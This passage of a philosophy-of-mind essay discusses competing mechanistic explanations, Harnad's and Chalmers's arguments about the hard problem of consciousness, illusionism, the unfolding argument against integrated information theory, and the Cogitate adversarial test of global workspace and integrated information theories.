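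Méloux and colleagues raise a third possibility, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a system. Before the operation, both models correctly predict every observation and the result of every intervention tried so far. If past success is enough, both therefore qualify, even though one would lead the surgeon to cut the wrong pathway. Requiring success on new interventions would rule that model out. But a model that correctly predicts the result of every possible intervention is true as a causal model, so prediction and control would then be the same standard as truth, not an alternative to it.

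The third answer is more helpful when people need a model for a limited purpose. If the surgeon can reach the tumour without touching P or Q, she can operate without knowing which model is true. If she has to cut one of them, she knows from the disjunction what to test. Suppose she gives the first model an 80% chance. Cutting Q then carries a 20% risk to the patient's speech. Suppose also that a test with an electric current identifies the right pathway 95% of the time. If it points to P, the risk of cutting Q falls to 0.2 × 0.05/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 1.3%.

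Choosing arbitrarily among explanations that fit can be a mistake even when no operation is planned. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when looking for circuits in a network, and found that the circuits for a single behaviour were not functionally interchangeable. A company that described one of these circuits to a regulator could therefore make claims about its system that an equally defensible analysis would not support.

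The three answers conflict most clearly over models that would make the same predictions under every possible intervention. Someone who believes there is a fact about the mechanism will still think at most one of these models is true, Harnad would see nothing left to test, and someone who wants only prediction and control would have no reason to choose between them. The clearest examples are Harnad's three T5 candidates, whose designers disagreed only about physics. Disputes in psychology are generally not over such models. Models that store pictures and models that store propositions, for instance, predict different effects of changing what is stored, even if nobody yet knows how to make the change.

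## Would anything be left unexplained once every capacity was explained?

Suppose the surgeon learns that pathway P produces her patient's words, and exactly how. She might still ask why human brains use P when Q could have done the same job. Evidence about evolution, development and learning could help answer that. Harnad and the philosopher David Chalmers believe another question would remain that such evidence could not answer: why does it feel like something to think, see or be in pain?

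### Why this mechanism and not an equivalent one?

Harnad points out that natural selection acts on what creatures do, but mechanisms that produce the same behaviour can require different amounts of resources, and selection can act on that difference too. Circuit 1 for XOR needs four gates and Circuit 2 needs five. If every gate uses energy, an animal with Circuit 1 needs slightly less food than one with Circuit 2.

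Ancestry also affects which circuit a species evolves. If a species already had a detector for "A and not B", it could get most of Circuit 2 by adding a second copy with the inputs swapped, even though Circuit 1 needs fewer resources. Biologists could test this explanation by looking for the single detector in related species. If animals learn the mechanism, biologists could change what young animals experience and see whether a different mechanism develops.

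Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, offer an explanation of this kind for why brains are recurrent, meaning that their connections form loops. A feedforward network, in which signals only move onward, can do anything a recurrent one can, but it usually needs many more neurons, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy. Some feedforward networks are more efficient at certain tasks, however, such as image recognition. Researchers can investigate the explanation by training artificial networks with limited numbers of units and seeing which designs succeed.

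Some of this history is probably lost, since synapses don't fossilise. Efficiency is also an uncertain guide to what evolved, because evolution keeps some wasteful designs. But these are ordinary gaps that new evidence can narrow.

### Harnad's argument about feeling

A person who burns a hand pulls it back, avoids using it while it heals, and is more careful afterwards. As Harnad (1994) says in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, we can understand how a mechanism might produce such behaviour and why it would have evolved. But the burn also hurts. His argument that a complete science of cognition would not explain this goes roughly as follows:

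1. Until researchers solve the easy problem of explaining what organisms can do, they have other mechanisms to try and test, and someone might still hope to find a job for feeling in one of the gaps.
2. A complete solution leaves no causal work undone. It accounts for every action, including everything people say about their feelings.
3. Yet feeling exists, as everyone who feels knows directly.
4. Feeling has no causal role in the solution. To give it one, we would have to suppose that it moves matter by a force of its own, which Harnad calls "telekinetic dualism".
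5. The solution therefore doesn't explain how or why organisms feel, and leaves nothing to adjust or test that might.

This is why Harnad thinks solving the easy problem would make the hard problem harder. (One sentence in *On the “Easy Problem” (EP) vs. the “Hard Problem” (HP)* swaps the two problems, but the sentences before it make his view clear.) In *Explaining the Mind* (2001), he calls the hard problem insoluble unless we accept telekinetic dualism.

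Harnad argues that finding the part of the brain that goes with feeling would not explain why people feel. In a hypothetical case, brains release a certain chemical only while a creature is feeling something. People who lose it become unconscious at once, and nobody can build a robot that does everything people do without it. Researchers would know that people need the chemical to do what they do, but not why its presence should feel like anything. In *Exchange with ChatGPT on the “Easy” and “Hard” Problem of Cognitive Science*, Harnad says the same of a perfect correlation between feeling and dopamine. In *Correlation VS. Causality* (2000), he compares such knowledge to perfect weather forecasts without a theory of the weather.

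The hard problem is different from the problem of other minds, which is that nobody can be certain that anyone else feels. An infallible lamp that lit up beside every creature that was feeling something would show which of Harnad's nine candidates feel, but not why any of them do.

The question of why feeling accompanies a mechanism is also different from underdetermination, because it would remain even if only one mechanism fit all the data. Harnad contrasts feelings with the unobservable quarks in his thought experiment about the nine candidates. A theory that includes quarks needs them to predict what we observe, but he thinks no model of the mind needs feelings in this way. When ChatGPT suggested that underdetermination was deeper in cognitive science than in physics, Harnad disagreed, because a theory of cognition applies physics just as engineering does. In 1994, however, he had written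 that the mind/body problem would always leave models of the mind more underdetermined than other theories.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that feeling has no effects. Baetu (2023) quotes and examines his argument in *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*. For Chalmers, a function is any causal role in producing behaviour, and we explain how a system performs a function by describing a mechanism that performs it. Such mechanisms could explain how people tell stimuli apart, direct their attention and report their mental states, but we could still ask why experience accompanies these functions.

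Chalmers compares explaining experience with explaining genes. Suppose someone accepts an explanation of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene. That person has misunderstood the word "gene", because a gene is just something that stores and transmits such information. Chalmers thinks someone could accept an explanation of every cognitive capacity, and still complain that nobody has explained experience, without misunderstanding anything.

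He also argues from zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but feel nothing. A zombie that touches a hot stove shouts and pulls its hand away but feels no pain.

1. We can conceive of zombies without contradicting ourselves.
2. If we can conceive of them in this way, they are possible.
3. If the physical facts settled whether a creature feels, zombies would not be possible.
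4. Therefore the physical facts do not settle it.

Dennett denies that zombies are possible. Others object to the inference from what is conceivable to what is possible, because people who knew no chemistry could conceive of water that was not H₂O, which is impossible. Chalmers can reply that those people were really conceiving of some other liquid that looks like water. The same explanation doesn't work for zombies, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

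Chalmers argues that two systems with the same causal organisation must have the same experiences, so he doesn't rule out machines that feel. If the experiences could differ, we could replace the parts of someone's brain one by one with chips that do the same jobs until the person's experience was different, and then switch back and forth. The experience would change each time, but the person would never notice, because the causal organisation would stay the same. Chalmers finds this implausible. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, replies that the premise guarantees the result, because if we stipulate that the person's behaviour stays the same, the person can't do anything to reveal the change. He suggests that feeling may be a physical property like heat, which a computer simulation of a furnace does not produce, but adds that this would still not explain what feeling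 does.

### Leaving feeling out of a model

Feeling could help cause what people do even if a complete model of their behavior left it out. A model of Circuit 2 accounts for every output of an XOR box without including a wire that carries "A or B", but if the box actually contains Circuit 1, that wire still affects the output. Likewise, even if engineers built a robot that did everything people do and felt nothing, feeling might still affect what people do. Baetu makes the related point that in zombies, a backup might do what feeling does in people.

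Harnad can answer that he means a complete model of people themselves. But such a model might include feeling under another name. For example, a full description of how the molecules in a pan of water move and collide already includes the heat that makes the water boil, even if it never uses the word "heat".

Some philosophers say the same about feelings. Identity theorists hold that pain is a certain physical state of the nervous system, so when that state makes someone pull a hand away, the pain makes them do it. Functionalists identify pain with a state that has a certain causal role, such as resulting from injury and leading to avoidance. On either view, the feeling is not something additional to the state, so no telekinetic force is needed. Both views are also consistent with Kim's exclusion principle, which rules out a second independent cause, because they posit only one cause.

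Harnad thinks identifying a feeling with its neural correlate begs the question. Scientists could identify lightning with an electrical discharge because instruments detect both and a causal theory unites them. Instruments also detect the neural activity and behaviour that go with pain, but not the feeling, and no theory explains why that activity hurts. Identity theorists can answer that identities don't need such an explanation. It makes little sense, for example, to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, though we can ask why people believe he was.

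Harnad weakens his case when he says, in the same article, that feelings are undoubtedly "in some way caused by and identical to" brain processes. If feelings are identical to brain processes, they do whatever those processes do, and he has to give up the claim that feelings have no causal role. He could still say that a causal account doesn't explain why some brain processes hurt and others don't feel like anything. This claim about what we can explain is much easier to defend than his claim about what feelings do.

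### Explaining why something seems to be left over

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish think we should explain why people *believe* that a causal account leaves something out. People are inclined to say that their experiences have private qualities that no scientific description could capture. According to Frankish, who calls his view illusionism, the brain represents its own states as having such qualities, but nothing has them.

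Harnad cannot easily dismiss this view, given his own premises. If a complete causal account explains everything people do, it explains why he writes that feeling has been left out. If feeling has no causal role, he would have written the same articles without feeling anything, so the articles are no evidence that he feels.

Harnad can reply that his evidence is the feeling itself, not his articles. An audience can be wrong about what happened on stage, but someone who seems to himself to be in agony is in agony. Frankish can answer that "seems" here means only that the brain makes a certain judgement, which need not feel like anything. Many people find this impossible to accept. Still, explaining how a brain makes such judgements is an easy problem in Harnad's sense, so illusionists have a research programme. If it succeeded, people would still disagree about whether it had explained feeling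 or only what people say about feeling.

### Are hard and easy problems really different in kind?

Baetu examines three ways of separating consciousness from everything that mechanisms can explain, and argues that none of them works. One is that consciousness, unlike other things in biology, can't be defined by what it does. But the redness of sunburnt skin has a mechanism, increased blood flow, even though the redness itself probably does nothing. Feeling could likewise have a causal explanation even if it had no effects, so Harnad can't infer that feeling is inexplicable just from its having no role.

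A second proposed difference is that we can explain every function associated with consciousness and still ask why experience accompanies those functions. Baetu replies that scientists often answer such questions. In the 1960s, immunologists could explain how cells regulate genes and make proteins, but not why sunburn accompanied these activities. They later found that the activities were part of the mechanism that produces sunburn. Several causal models of consciousness are still possible. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux suggested that a threat causes defensive behaviour and the feeling of fear separately, in which case explaining the behaviour would not explain the fear. According to other theories, some of the functions help to produce awareness, so explaining them would at least help to explain it.

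Evidence from patients with brain damage doesn't settle whether awareness helps people act. People with blindsight can guess correctly about objects they say they can't see, but they bump into those objects when no one prompts them to guess. Their lack of awareness may explain this, or the damage may have caused the loss of awareness and the loss of ability separately. To find out, researchers would have to change awareness alone, which is impossible if awareness is identical with a brain state.

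The third supposed difference is that data about experience are private. Baetu points out that experimenters can measure some aspects of experience. When an image is very faint, people may say they can't see it but still do better than chance when asked to guess. The gap between the faintest image they report seeing and the faintest they can guess correctly is public data about awareness, and a mechanism could explain it.

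Baetu claims only that these criteria can't rule out in advance that a mechanism will explain consciousness. This is a good reason to distrust quick proofs that the hard problem is insoluble. But his sunburn example lacks the feature that troubles Harnad and Chalmers. Once we know that blood is red and that more of it is flowing through the skin, the only puzzle left about the skin's colour is why red looks the way it does, which is the hard problem again.

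### The unfolding argument

Some scientists have tried to close the gap with a theory of which physical systems are conscious. In integrated information theory, a system's consciousness depends on a quantity called phi (Φ), which measures how much the system's parts affect one another as an integrated whole. Feedforward networks, which have no loops, have a Φ of zero, so they are not conscious under this theory. Recurrent processing theory also requires loops for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues call these causal structure theories because they tie consciousness to how a system's parts interact rather than to what the system does.

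The objection relies on "unfolding" a recurrent network into a feedforward one. Consider a circuit that receives 0s and 1s one at a time and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A recurrent version needs a single XOR, whose output loops back to be combined with the next digit. For three digits, we can replace the loop with two XORs in a row. The first combines the first two digits, and the second combines that result with the third. The two versions give the same answer for all eight possible inputs, but the feedforward version has no loops.

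Doerig and colleagues cite theorems that networks of either kind can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring their internal workings.
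4. We can't assume in advance that a particular kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what we are trying to find out.

Doerig et al. (2019) conclude that causal structure theories face a dilemma over a feedforward system that behaves exactly like a conscious recurrent one. If supporters of these theories accept that the feedforward system is conscious, the theories are false. If they deny it, no experiment can show that the theories are right.

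A surgeon might replace the parts of a patient's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say that the rain sounded like music. Doerig and colleagues also describe networks with very high Φ that report nothing unusual, because one part applies a complicated transformation and the next part reverses it. According to integrated information theory, such a network could report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham.

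The argument requires only that a feedforward copy of a whole brain be possible, even though building one would be impractical. Unfolding the brain with one copy per millisecond would take 60,000 copies for a single minute. Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be a useful sign of consciousness in humans, whose brains have to process information efficiently, but they deny that this shows that consciousness is Φ. They also exempt from their argument theories that define consciousness by a function, such as making information available throughout the brain, because the unfolded system would have the same function.

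In one reply, summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), supporters of integrated information theory argue that it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human brain when judging whether a system is conscious. They also accuse Doerig and colleagues of assuming a behaviourist or functionalist view from the start. Another possible reply is to reject the fourth premise. If a theory did well in people, whose reports we trust, we might reasonably use it to judge systems whose reports we have less reason to trust.

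*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) answers that integrated information theory separates consciousness from everything measurable, which leaves consciousness with no causal power. If so, we could not trust anyone's reports of their experience, but the theory's axioms rest on such reports.

The objection that consciousness would have no causal power seems too strong. An unfolded brain would produce the same reports without loops, but the loops in our own brains would still help to produce ours, just as the "A or B" wire helps to produce Circuit 1's output. The problem about evidence is harder to avoid. We could open the two systems to see which one had loops, but we would still need an independent reason to think that only that one was conscious.

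### Are all theories of consciousness in the same position?

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue that the problem affects nearly every current theory. An experiment produces a set of data, o. Researchers apply the theory to the data about the inside of the system to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(o). They use reports or other behaviour to infer the actual experience, inf(o). The theory is false if inf(o) is not in pred(o).

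Suppose a theory correctly predicts that someone who reports seeing a cat is seeing one. We then replace the person with a system that gives the same report but is so different inside that the theory predicts no experience. The experimenter still infers that it sees a cat, so the theory fails. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if predictions and inferences are independent, such a substitution will refute any theory that makes informative predictions.

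A theorist can avoid this by making the prediction depend strictly on the report. If, under the theory, a system sees a cat whenever it reports one, no substitution or experiment can produce a mismatch, so the theory is unfalsifiable. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) starts from a version of this dilemma to argue that language models are not conscious.

The argument is valid if we interpret reports the same way whatever is inside the system, but in practice we don't. We believe people who say they see a cat partly because we know they are like us, and few of us would believe a recording that played the same words. A theorist could therefore restrict the tests to humans and perhaps some other animals. The theory would then be testable within that group, but its claims about very different systems would rest on extrapolation. Kleiner and Hoel blame the way researchers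 test theories more than any particular theory, and suggest that the testing method may have to change.

### Testing two theories on human brains

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest test of this restricted kind, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts it widely. Its supporters give an important role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while supporters of integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on areas at the back.

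Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance what would count against each. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. They had to watch for particular targets, so only some kinds of image mattered to the task. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, measured magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy.

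| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global neuronal workspace theory predicted | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | Mostly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but information about orientation was mostly absent from the prefrontal cortex |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses |
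| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise the image, briefly | The planned analysis supported neither theory; an exploratory one found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

The missing second response is a serious problem for workspace theory, because the same experiment detected strong prefrontal responses when images appeared, and responses elsewhere in the brain when they disappeared. The lack of lasting synchrony is the most direct problem for integrated information theory, but that result is less secure because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the researchers looked for synchrony. Activity at the back of the brain also did not maintain information about orientation, although people could presumably see which way a face was pointing throughout.

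Ferrante and colleagues declined to give an overall verdict. They tested the predictions of the theories' supporters about where and when certain brain activity would occur, but didn't directly test Φ or the idea of a workspace. Supporters could therefore revise the predictions about brain areas and keep each theory's central idea. The participants also saw every image clearly, so the experiment didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception.

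Tests like this can rule out claims about which brain activity goes with which experience, and in humans this doesn't require solving the hard problem first. If one theory passed every test, an identity theorist might conclude that we had found the state that is identical to experience. Chalmers, a co-author of the study, has said that he expects systematic principles to connect brain activity with experience, and could regard the result as progress towards them. Harnad would call it another correlation. All three would accept the same data, so further successes of this kind would not settle their disagreement.

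Researchers are now trying to improve the measurements. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson of the Cogitate test is about what scientists measure, since different theories can make the same predictions about brain areas. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. These experiments could provide recordings from single neurons, which the human study lacked. But the animals can't say what they see, so researchers will have to infer it from their behavior.
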